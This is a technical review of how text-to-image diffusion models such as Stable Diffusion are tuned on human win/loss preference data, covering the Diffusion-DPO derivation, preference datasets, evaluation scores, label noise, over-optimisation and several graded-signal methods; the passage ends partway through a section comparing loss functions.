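# Graded versus win/loss preference signals in tuning text-to-image diffusion models, and their effect on over-optimisation

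## How an image generator is tuned on win/loss choices

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt, by removing noise from a random starting pattern over many small steps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) are openly available examples on which researchers have tried many tuning methods. Their initial training, on captioned images, teaches them what pictures look like and which words go with them, but little about which of two plausible pictures a person would prefer. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the familiar results: wrong numbers of objects, deformed bodies, styles that most people dislike, and harmful content.

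Developers therefore add a second, much shorter round of training on human choices. The data usually consists of pairs of images made from the same prompt, each pair with a win/loss label that records which image somebody preferred but not by how much. Since 2024, researchers have published several methods that estimate the quality gap between the two images and use it in training as a graded signal. Some of these researchers claim that this gives better images and also reduces over-optimisation, in which a measured score keeps rising while the quality that people see falls. Most of these methods modify Diffusion-DPO, a baseline that trains on win/loss labels alone.

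### Learning to remove noise

Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ (in Stable Diffusion, a compressed numerical version of one). The training program picks a random time step $t$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with mean 0 and variance 1 for every value in the image, and adds the noise to a scaled-down copy of the image:

$$x_t=\sigma_t\,\epsilon+\alpha_t\,x_0$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, so that by the last step $T$ almost nothing but noise remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the time step and the prompt $c$, and outputs a guess at the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that guess:

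$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DM}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\omega(\lambda_t)\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, $\lambda_t=\log(\alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2)$ measures how much image is left relative to noise, and $\omega$ sets how much each noise level counts. *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and, at each step, removes part of the noise that the network predicts.

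A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, which the network takes as input at every step. The network was trained on captioned images, so its prediction depends on the words, and the same shapeless blur comes out differently under "grey cat" and under "mountain lake". Most samplers amplify this effect with classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler multiplies the difference by a factor called the guidance scale. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) found that people usually preferred an early SDXL variant's images at a scale of 9 to its images at a scale of 3, so two images from one model can differ in appeal because of a sampling setting alone.

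### From choices to scores

Turning choices into numbers requires a model of how people choose. The most common one, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, gives each image a score $r$ and makes the probability of a win depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(x^w\succ x^l\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The superscripts mark the winner and loser, and $\sigma$ with an argument in brackets is the sigmoid function, not the noise level above. Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An image that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities.

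A reward model is a network that outputs a score $r$ for an image and its prompt. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log\sigma(r^w-r^l)$ over many labelled pairs. Each label is binary, but the fitted scores are graded because the network is fitted to thousands of choices between similar images. If one kind of image beats another nine times in ten, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 2.2.

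Thurstone's older model, from 1927, treats perceived quality as noisy. Each image's quality is a draw from a Gaussian distribution, and the image with the higher draw wins:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the $\mu$'s are average qualities and the $s$'s are spreads. In "Case V", the simplest version, the draws are independent and the spreads are equal. After rescaling, the curve lies very close to the Bradley-Terry sigmoid. Thurstone's version is useful in practice because the gap in quality between two images also has a Gaussian distribution, so we can calculate how large the gap probably was, given which image won. Li and colleagues build their method on that calculation.

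### Deriving the Diffusion-DPO loss

Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had devised for language models a year earlier. The steps below follow the full derivation in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

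The starting point is a goal that DPO shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tuned model $p_\theta$ should produce images with high reward without moving far from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x_0)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

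The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, describe the penalty as a guard against over-optimisation.

This problem has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the whole expression equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\Vert p^*)$ plus a constant, where

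$$p^*(x_0\mid c)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\,\exp\big(r(c,x_0)/\beta\big)}{Z(c)}$$

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $p^*$. Its probabilities are the reference model's, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward and divided by $Z(c)$ so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, because it is a sum over all possible images.

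DPO avoids $Z$ by reading the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x_0)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the $Z$ terms cancel. Putting the trainable model in the place of $p^*$ leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0^l\mid c)}\right)$$

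A language model can compute the probability of its output directly because it assigns a probability to each word it writes. A diffusion model can't do this, because the probability of a finished image is a sum over every noisy path $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that could have led to it. Wallace and colleagues work around this problem in four steps.

1. They define reward and KL penalty over whole denoising paths. The same algebra then gives the same loss, with the probability of a path where the probability of an image stood. An image's reward becomes an average over the paths that end in it.
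2. Sampling the model's own paths backwards from a given image is intractable. They substitute paths from the forward process, which only requires adding noise to the image.
3. The log-probability ratio of a path is a sum of ratios for its single steps, or $T$ times their average. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality taking the average outside it gives an upper bound on the loss. Minimising the bound lets training handle one random time step at a time.
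4. The average log-ratio for one step is a difference between two KL divergences, each measuring how far a model's denoising step lies from the true one. All these steps are Gaussians with matching variance, so each divergence reduces to a squared distance between means, and that is a squared noise-prediction error up to a weight.

What remains of the image's log-probability ratio is a comparison of denoising errors. In Li and colleagues' notation the quantity is

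$$\delta_\theta(c,x_t,t)=-\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\Big)$$

This is the implicit reward: how much better the tuned model denoises an image than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Diff\text{-}DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\big(\delta_\theta(c,x_t^w,t)-\delta_\theta(c,x_t^l,t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

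Each update takes a pair of images, adds noise to both at the same time step, runs the tuned and frozen networks on each, and compares the four denoising errors. The label only determines which image carries the $w$. The loss falls when the tuned model gets better at denoising the winner or worse at denoising the loser, so a falling loss does not prove that the winners have become more likely.

The second step is the most contested. Kim and colleagues object that a model does not pass through noised copies of dataset images when it generates, so the training signal only approximates the behaviour it is supposed to correct. The objection applies equally to a graded method that keeps the same denoising comparison and changes only other parts of the method.

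### The pairs

Most of this work uses the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Kirstain and colleagues built a web application in which anyone could type a prompt and receive two images. The user picked one or declared a tie, the application replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this repeated until the user changed the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, at various guidance scales. The judges were therefore people who wanted a particular picture, and outsiders have trouble guessing their choices. Expert annotators, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, matched the users' choices 68.0% of the time under a scoring rule that gave random guessing 56.8%.

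Pick-a-Pic v2, the enlarged second version, holds 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts according to *FestDPO* (2026), but *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) gives 959,040 pairs. Ties probably account for the difference, since they made up roughly an eighth of the data and Wallace and colleagues removed them before training. Declaring a tie was the only way users of the application could indicate the size of a preference, so removing ties also removed that information. Some prompts also recur much more often than others. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the examples in the first version used a prompt that occurred more than 50 times.

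Paid annotators judged most of the pairs in HPD v3, the third Human Preference Dataset. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.08 million images and 1.17 million pairs from three sources. They ran newer generators on the prompts from the previous edition, HPD v2. They also collected 57,759 high-quality photographs, captioned them with software, and generated rival images from the captions. Finally, they took 331,955 images from users of the commercial generator Midjourney, along with those users' own selections. For the first two sources, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, after passing a test against choices made by professional artists. Only pairs with high agreement were used for training (the paper gives the threshold as 90% in one place and 95% in another). Average agreement was 76.5%, against 59.9% in HPD v2. The share of annotators who chose the winner could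 serve as a graded signal, but the training pair records only which image won.

### The scores that serve as yardsticks

Having people judge every tuned model is expensive, so papers mostly report automatic scores. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) and Li and colleagues, for example, use the usual five: PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward, the LAION aesthetic score and CLIP. The test prompts typically come from Pick-a-Pic (500 prompts), the HPS v2 benchmark (3,200) and PartiPrompts (1,632, or a sample of them). Papers report either the average score or the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image scores higher than the original model's.

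CLIP is a network that maps images and texts to vectors in one space, where the closeness of two vectors measures how well a caption fits a picture. It was not trained on preferences. PickScore and HPS v2 are versions of CLIP trained further on human choices, made by Pick-a-Pic users for PickScore and by hired annotators for HPS v2. PickScore's loss is in effect the Bradley-Terry loss with an added target of 50% for ties. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another vision-language network, and was trained on annotators' rankings of four to nine images per prompt. The LAION aesthetic score comes from ratings of single images, including photographs from the AVA collection and generated pictures from Simulacra. It ignores the prompt, as Lee and colleagues point out, so it does not penalise a beautiful picture of the wrong thing.

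Ma and colleagues compared how often each score was higher for the image that people chose, using the test sets of four preference collections. They included their own score, HPS v3, which uses the much larger vision-language model Qwen2-VL.

| Score | Human judgements behind it | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPD v2 test set | HPD v3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
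| LAION aesthetic | ratings of single images | 57.4% | 56.8% | 76.8% | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | rankings by hired annotators, about 137,000 pairs | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | about 584,000 choices by Pick-a-Pic users | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | about 645,000 choices by hired annotators | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPS v3 | HPD v3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

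PickScore beats HPS v2 on Pick-a-Pic but loses to it on HPD v2. Each score does best on the kind of choices it was trained on. On HPD v3, whose images come from newer generators and from cameras, the older scores' accuracy drops to between 49% and 66%. These figures measure only ordering, so a score can rank every pair correctly and still get the sizes of the gaps wrong. That error matters little when the score is used for evaluation, but a good deal when it supplies graded signals.

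These scores also show that Diffusion-DPO can be a weak baseline. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Pick-a-Pic prompts, it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.2073 to 0.2109 on PickScore and from −0.14 to 0.10 on ImageReward. Supervised fine-tuning, which does not use the losing images, reached 0.2128 and 0.58. On SDXL the order reversed. Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward from 0.74 to 0.84, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 0.60. A likely reason is that the Pick-a-Pic images come mostly from models stronger than Stable Diffusion 1.5, so imitating them helps that model but holds back SDXL. Because supervised fine-tuning can beat Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a graded method that also does so has not yet shown that the grading caused the improvement.

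### Fixed pairs or fresh images

Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed collection of image pairs and never on the model's own output. Following the original recipe, Li and colleagues train for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs in each, or nearly five passes through Pick-a-Pic v2. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the current model generates new images, a reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Fan and colleagues did this in *DPOK* (2023), treating denoising as a series of decisions and scoring the result with ImageReward. Xu and colleagues also used ImageReward, but they stopped denoising at a random point among the last steps, scored the predicted image, and passed the score's gradient directly back into the generator. To prevent rapid overfitting, they had to scale that loss down and mix in the ordinary noise-prediction loss.

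Fresh images have an advantage because the feedback on them reflects what the model does now and comes as a number instead of a win/loss choice. However, Lee and colleagues say that the reinforcement-learning methods require a lot of computation and are usually unstable, and that passing gradients back from a very large reward model is prohibitive.

The scorer can also be wrong. Fan and colleagues checked ImageReward against human labels before using it. It agreed with people on 86% of pairs for simple prompts about colour and 74% for prompts about counting, but only 65% for the complex prompts that real users write. A generator under reinforcement learning keeps producing images until some score well, and some of those will score well because of the scorer's mistakes.

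### Over-optimisation

The standard measurement of that last problem comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton needed to know the true preference for every answer a model might give, which no group of people could supply. They therefore used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's choices and optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell.

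The fall followed a regular curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed $d(a-b\,d)$, which peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. Under reinforcement learning it followed $d(a-b\log d)$. The constants $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and with larger proxies the gold score began to fall later. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty, like the one weighted by $\beta$ in the derivation above, gave no better gold score at a given distance from the start and had much the same effect as stopping early.

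An image generator is over-optimised when further training raises its measured score but lowers the quality people see. Many papers call this reward hacking. Diffusion-DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward is fitted to a limited set of noisy choices, so it can be over-optimised too. There is no gold model for pictures, so researchers have to rely on human judges or on off-target metrics, which are quality measures not used in training. These metrics can show when the training score has risen without a real improvement in quality.

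Which metrics count as off-target depends on the training data. PickScore hardly qualifies for a generator tuned on Pick-a-Pic, because it was trained on an earlier release of the same users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than untuned CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. HPS v2 is a doubtful check on a generator tuned on HPD v3, because that dataset extends HPD v2, on which HPS v2 was trained, and reuses its prompts. ImageReward is less closely related to Pick-a-Pic and HPD v3. Even scores trained on separate human data may share faults, since PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION aesthetic score all build on CLIP and could miss the same defects.

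## What a win/loss label leaves out

When Diffusion-DPO training begins, the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so every image has an implicit reward of zero. The gradient of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-(1-\sigma(u))\nabla u$, where $u$ is the scaled difference in implicit reward between winner and loser. At $u=0$, the factor $1-\sigma(u)$ is one half for every pair, so a pair with one ruined image gets the same weight as a pair that the same person might judge differently the next day. The factor later shrinks for pairs that the model has learned to separate, at a rate that depends on how easily the model fits each pair. The label doesn't record how much better anyone found the winner.

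### Ties and near ties

Kirstain and colleagues tried three designs for the Pick-a-Pic application: four images without a tie option, two images without one, and two images with one. They chose the last, which gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Most later work discards the ties. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) follows the Diffusion-DPO recipe and reports that this removes approximately 12% of the pairs (the two published sizes of Pick-a-Pic v2 imply 11.2%). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which deals with language models, likewise reports that DPO datasets typically contain only clear preferences.

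Ties carry information about the size of a preference. In *Which cycling environment appears safer?* (2024), people compared pairs of street images, and a network learned a safety score from their choices. When the training data included ties, the network scored tied images close together and other pairs further apart. Without ties, this separation was much weaker.

Discarding declared ties still leaves many close calls in the data. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) groups the Pick-a-Pic votes by prompt and by the two models that made the images. Of the 5,016 comparisons with at least 10 non-tie votes, 710 (14.2%) came within 10 percentage points of an even split. The median winner among these had about 54.5% of the votes, and Lee estimates that confirming such a lead would take about 1,600 votes. (The paper's formula, 2.63 divided by the squared distance from one half, gives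 about 1,300.) Each comparison pools different images from the same two models, so the share of near ties among individual image pairs could be higher or lower. Lee also examined Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. The median tie rate there was 11.4% overall but 21.1% for chatbots within 10 points of each other, so discarding ties removes a larger share of the votes where the gaps are small.

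### How binary votes carry the gap in aggregate

A collection of binary votes can still reveal the size of a gap. Suppose 100 people compare the same two images and 70 prefer the first. If $d$ is the difference between the two scores, the average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(d)-0.3\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.7$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=0.7$, at $d=\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. The dissenting votes stop the difference from growing any further.

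With only one vote, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$ and its slope is $\sigma(d)-1$. The slope is negative at every finite $d$, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps pushing $\sigma(d)$ towards 1, whether 99% of people would agree with the vote or 51%. In the 70-to-30 case, there is also a 30% chance that the single rater belongs to the minority, and training then favours the image that most people like less.

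Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic have one label, but a network shares its parameters across pairs, so an update on one pair changes the scores of similar pairs. Conflicting labels on similar pairs therefore limit each other's effect, much as the 30 dissenters do. This works less well the more the network memorises individual labels. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore for 4,000 steps with 128 examples each, which is less than one pass through their training set, and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data. The usual Diffusion-DPO run makes nearly five passes through a larger collection, though its tiny learning rate limits memorisation. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* uses $5\times10^{-9}$ because smaller rates helped to avoid overfitting. Still, a reward model trained as briefly as PickScore probably averages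 over raters better than a generator trained on each label several times.

Even a perfect average of win/loss labels measures how reliably people choose one image over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. If two images differ only in a small but obvious flaw, nearly everyone will choose the flawless one, so the gap between their fitted Bradley-Terry scores will be very large even though the improvement is slight. A 50–50 split can mean that nobody sees a difference or that two groups have strong and opposite tastes.

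One way around this is to collect ratings as well as comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) does this for 150 paintings. Five experts rated every painting on five aesthetic dimensions, and five experts judged each of 1,836 pairs. The paper then combines the comparisons and ratings into scores from 1 to 5. The comparisons alone required at least 9,180 judgements, or about 61 per painting, which would be impractical for a million generated images.

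### Disagreement and wrong labels

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 25 people a pair of images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen of them preferred the image that the dataset records as the loser. The original user may have had unusual taste, or a picture in mind that the prompt did not describe. The researchers consider the label on another example, a picture of the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, a mistake. Nothing in the data distinguishes a mistaken label from one that reflects a user's taste or unstated intention.

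Zhang and colleagues measured the damage by reversing a random share of the Pick-a-Pic labels and then running ordinary Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ImageReward score fell from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.05 with 10% reversed, 0.00 with 20% and −0.05 with 30%. By their calculation, reversing 20% removed 52% of the gain from Diffusion-DPO. SDXL was somewhat more robust. Its ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 with 20% reversed, and its PickScore did not fall with 10% reversed.

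The aggregation argument explains part of this. If a fraction $f$ of labels is reversed at random, an image that truly wins with probability $p$ appears to win with probability $p(1-f)+(1-p)f$. With $f=0.2$, a 90% favourite looks like a 74% favourite, and the best-fitting gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. The order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but every gap looks smaller than it is. As Zhang and colleagues point out, real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly. They may well cluster on pairs that are hard to judge.

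Adaptive-DPO needs no outside estimate of quality. It compares the current model with averaged copies of its earlier states and gives a pair less weight when these copies contradict the pair's label or differ much from one another. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, the pairs it marked as suspect contained more of the reversed labels. However, a near tie or a minority taste can look as suspect as an accidental click, so the measure confuses the size of the gap between two images with the reliability of their label.

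### When both images get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both the winning and the losing image, as long as the difference between their implicit rewards widens. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Diffusion-SDPO*. Over 2,000 training steps, the difference widened as intended, but the denoising errors on winners and losers both tended to rise. With longer training, PickScore and HPS v2 first improved and then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

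Let $\mathcal L^w$ be half the amount by which the tuned model's squared error on the winner exceeds the reference model's (minus half the implicit reward), and $\mathcal L^l$ the same for the loser. Up to a common factor, one training step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta(\nabla\mathcal L^w-\lambda\nabla\mathcal L^l)$, with $\lambda=1$ in ordinary Diffusion-DPO. To first order, the winner's error then changes by

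$$\Delta\mathcal L^w\approx-\eta\left(\lVert\nabla\mathcal L^w\rVert^2-\lambda\,\nabla\mathcal L^w\cdot\nabla\mathcal L^l\right)$$

If the two gradients point in unrelated or opposing directions, their dot product is zero or negative and the winner's error doesn't rise. If they point in similar directions, making the loser worse also makes the winner worse, and this outweighs the direct improvement to the winner when $\lambda>\lVert\nabla\mathcal L^w\rVert^2/(\nabla\mathcal L^w\cdot\nabla\mathcal L^l)$.

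Computing these gradients over all the network's parameters is slow, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients $g^w$ and $g^l$ with respect to the network's output, which training computes anyway:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g^w\rVert^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

They limit the result to between 0 and 1, and set it to 1 when the dot product isn't positive. The constant $\mu$ leaves a safety margin for the approximation. Only the loser's gradient is multiplied by $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$. The guarantee holds strictly for the slow version and for very small steps, but the two versions scored almost the same on PickScore (0.2176 and 0.2174). The fast one added about one second to a step of 183 seconds.

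These are the results on the HPS v2 prompts:

| Training | SD 1.5 PickScore | SD 1.5 HPS v2 | SD 1.5 ImageReward | SDXL PickScore | SDXL HPS v2 | SDXL ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.05 | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.66 | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
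| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.62 | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguarded model's images beat the Diffusion-DPO model's on 66% of prompts by PickScore, 79% by HPS v2 and 72% by ImageReward, but only 52.5% by CLIP. Supervised fine-tuning, which ignores the losing images, does about as well. This is less surprising given that $\mu$ was 0.9 in this run, which can cut the losing image's gradient to a tenth or less. Holding $\lambda$ constant throughout training was enough to reach a PickScore of 0.2158, more than half of the improvement. The SDXL results are better evidence for the safeguard itself, because supervised fine-tuning harms that model, but the gains over Diffusion-DPO there are small.

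The safeguard uses the same win/loss labels as before, with no information about quality gaps. It depends on the directions of two gradients, so a near tie between two very different pictures can still affect training at full strength. Yet it kept PickScore and HPS v2 from declining in longer runs. A graded method that also reduces the push away from losing images could show the same benefit for the same reason, whether or not its grades are useful.

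### Replacing the losing image

*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) criticises the images as much as the labels. Both pictures in a typical pair come from a generator, and the winner may have distorted details or unnatural colours. Training on the label moves the model towards that picture and away from a worse one, without showing it what a good picture would be.

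Their alternative needs no human comparisons. They started with 25,096 professional photographs from HPD v3 and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. In each photograph, a saliency detector marked a region likely to attract attention, and an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 redrew that region, usually badly. They labelled the photograph the winner and the altered copy the loser. They then dropped pairs whose PickScores differed by less than 0.02. From the remaining 4,041 pairs, they kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScores.

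The first stage of training taught the model to favour photographs over its own fresh samples, and the second was ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two-stage method matched Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs, scoring 21.04 against 21.03 on PickScore (here multiplied by 100) and 0.38 against 0.33 on ImageReward. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it led by 1.08 to 0.97 on ImageReward and by 12.77 to 10.79 on HPS v3.

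In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the new model to Diffusion-DPO. The margins in individual categories are based on very few prompts. For example, a 60% win rate for anime means 9 prompts out of 15.

The contrast between 512 pairs and 851,000 is less dramatic than it sounds, because most of the gain came from the first stage, which generates new images throughout. That stage alone raised HPS v3 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 5.98 to 6.83, while the 512 pairs alone reached only 6.11. Neither PickScore nor HPS v3 is a clean off-target metric, since PickScore helped to choose the training data and HPS v3 learned partly from comparisons involving the same collection of photographs. Without any filtering or selection, ImageReward rose only from 0.16 to 0.22.

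The result that fits the argument least well comes from Chen and colleagues' own work. When they applied the same two stages to popular AI-generated pictures from the image-sharing site Civitai, ImageReward reached 0.74 and HPS v3 reached 8.67, compared with 0.38 and 7.33 for photographs. Good winners evidently help, but they don't have to be real photographs, and their quality may matter more than any information about the gap between winner and loser.

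### Replacing the human rater

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, start from the cost of human labels. Synthetic labels from a vision-language model are cheap, but their errors are systematic, so collecting more of them doesn't average the errors away. DeDPO uses a small human-labelled sample to correct them. Let $\ell(z)$ be the Diffusion-DPO loss of a pair under the human label $z$, and $\ell(\hat z)$ its loss under the synthetic label. With $n$ pairs in total, $n_h$ of them labelled by people, the loss is

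$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\hat z)+\frac1{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big(\ell(z)-\ell(\hat z)\big)$$

If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the two synthetic terms cancel on average, so the expected loss equals the loss that human labels on every pair would give, however bad the synthetic labels are.

The correction can be large for a single pair. Pham and colleagues rewrite Diffusion-DPO as binary classification, with a target of 1 if people prefer the first image and 0 otherwise. When a quarter of the pairs have human labels, their correction moves the synthetic target by four times the difference between the human and synthetic labels. If the human chose the first image and the synthetic rater the second, the target becomes 4, and at the start of training the pair's gradient is seven times its usual size. Over many similar pairs the excesses cancel out. But people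 and models presumably disagree most often on near ties, where a single human label is least trustworthy.

The main experiment used FiFA-5K, a filtered set of 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Pham and colleagues kept 1,250 of the labels and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B label the other 3,750 pairs. The table gives PickScores, again multiplied by 100, on the PartiPrompts set:

| Training on FiFA-5K | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
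|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic labels | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic labels | 21.91 | 22.83 |

So DeDPO makes up for the missing human labels, at least by this measure. The differences are small, and they nearly disappear on HPD v2, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.61 with either 1,250 or 5,000 human labels, 21.69 with the uncorrected mixture, and 21.66 with DeDPO.

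Another comparison casts doubt on the explanation. Qwen agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs, and CLIP on about 50%, which is chance. DeDPO still reached 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with CLIP's labels on FiFA-5K. Labels without information shouldn't improve on the 21.76 that the human labels gave alone, so part of the gain may come from the changed loss, for instance through larger updates. Pham and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the SDXL images for 200 prompts, and it preferred DeDPO to fully human-labelled training by about 57% to 30%. Yet the two models' PickScores differ by only 0.01, and a language model's judgments can't establish which measure is right.

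### The case for keeping the label binary

A binary choice takes one click. Kirstain and colleagues had collected 968,965 of them from 6,394 users by the time they published, without paying anyone to judge. Diffusion-DPO can train on such choices alone, whereas a graded signal needs repeated votes on the same pair, ratings on a scale that raters use consistently, or a reward model.

The order of two images is also much easier to establish than the size of the gap between them. If 70 of 100 raters prefer one image, most people almost certainly would too. But the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 61% to 79%, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap between 0.45 and 1.3, a threefold range.

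An error in the size of a preference gap can also do more harm than a wrong win/loss label. At the start of training, a wrong win/loss label pushes the model in the wrong direction with a weight of one half, the same as any other label. Depending on how the loss uses the gap, an error in it can give one pair as much weight as many pairs.

Using a reward model removes the need for repeated votes, but its scores come largely from the same binary choices. The gaps between PickScore's scores can average out individual users' whims, and CLIP's earlier training adds some general knowledge of images. Still, the scores include no direct report from users of how much better the chosen picture was.

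## Four ways to put the quality gap into the training loss

Most of the graded methods keep Diffusion-DPO's comparison of denoising errors and change only the loss applied to its result. For one pair of images at one time step, let

$$v=\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\big(\delta_\theta(c,x_t^w,t)-\delta_\theta(c,x_t^l,t)\big)$$

be the scaled difference in implicit reward between winner and loser. It starts at zero and rises as the tuned model gets better at denoising the winner relative to the loser. If $\ell$ is the loss on the pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction $-\frac{d\ell}{dv}\nabla v$. Call the factor $-d\ell/dv$ the push. When it is positive, training widens the difference between the two images; when it is negative, training narrows it.

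For ordinary Diffusion-DPO,

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(v),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dv}=-\sigma(-v)$$

The push starts at 0.5 and fades as $v$ grows, but never quite reaches zero.

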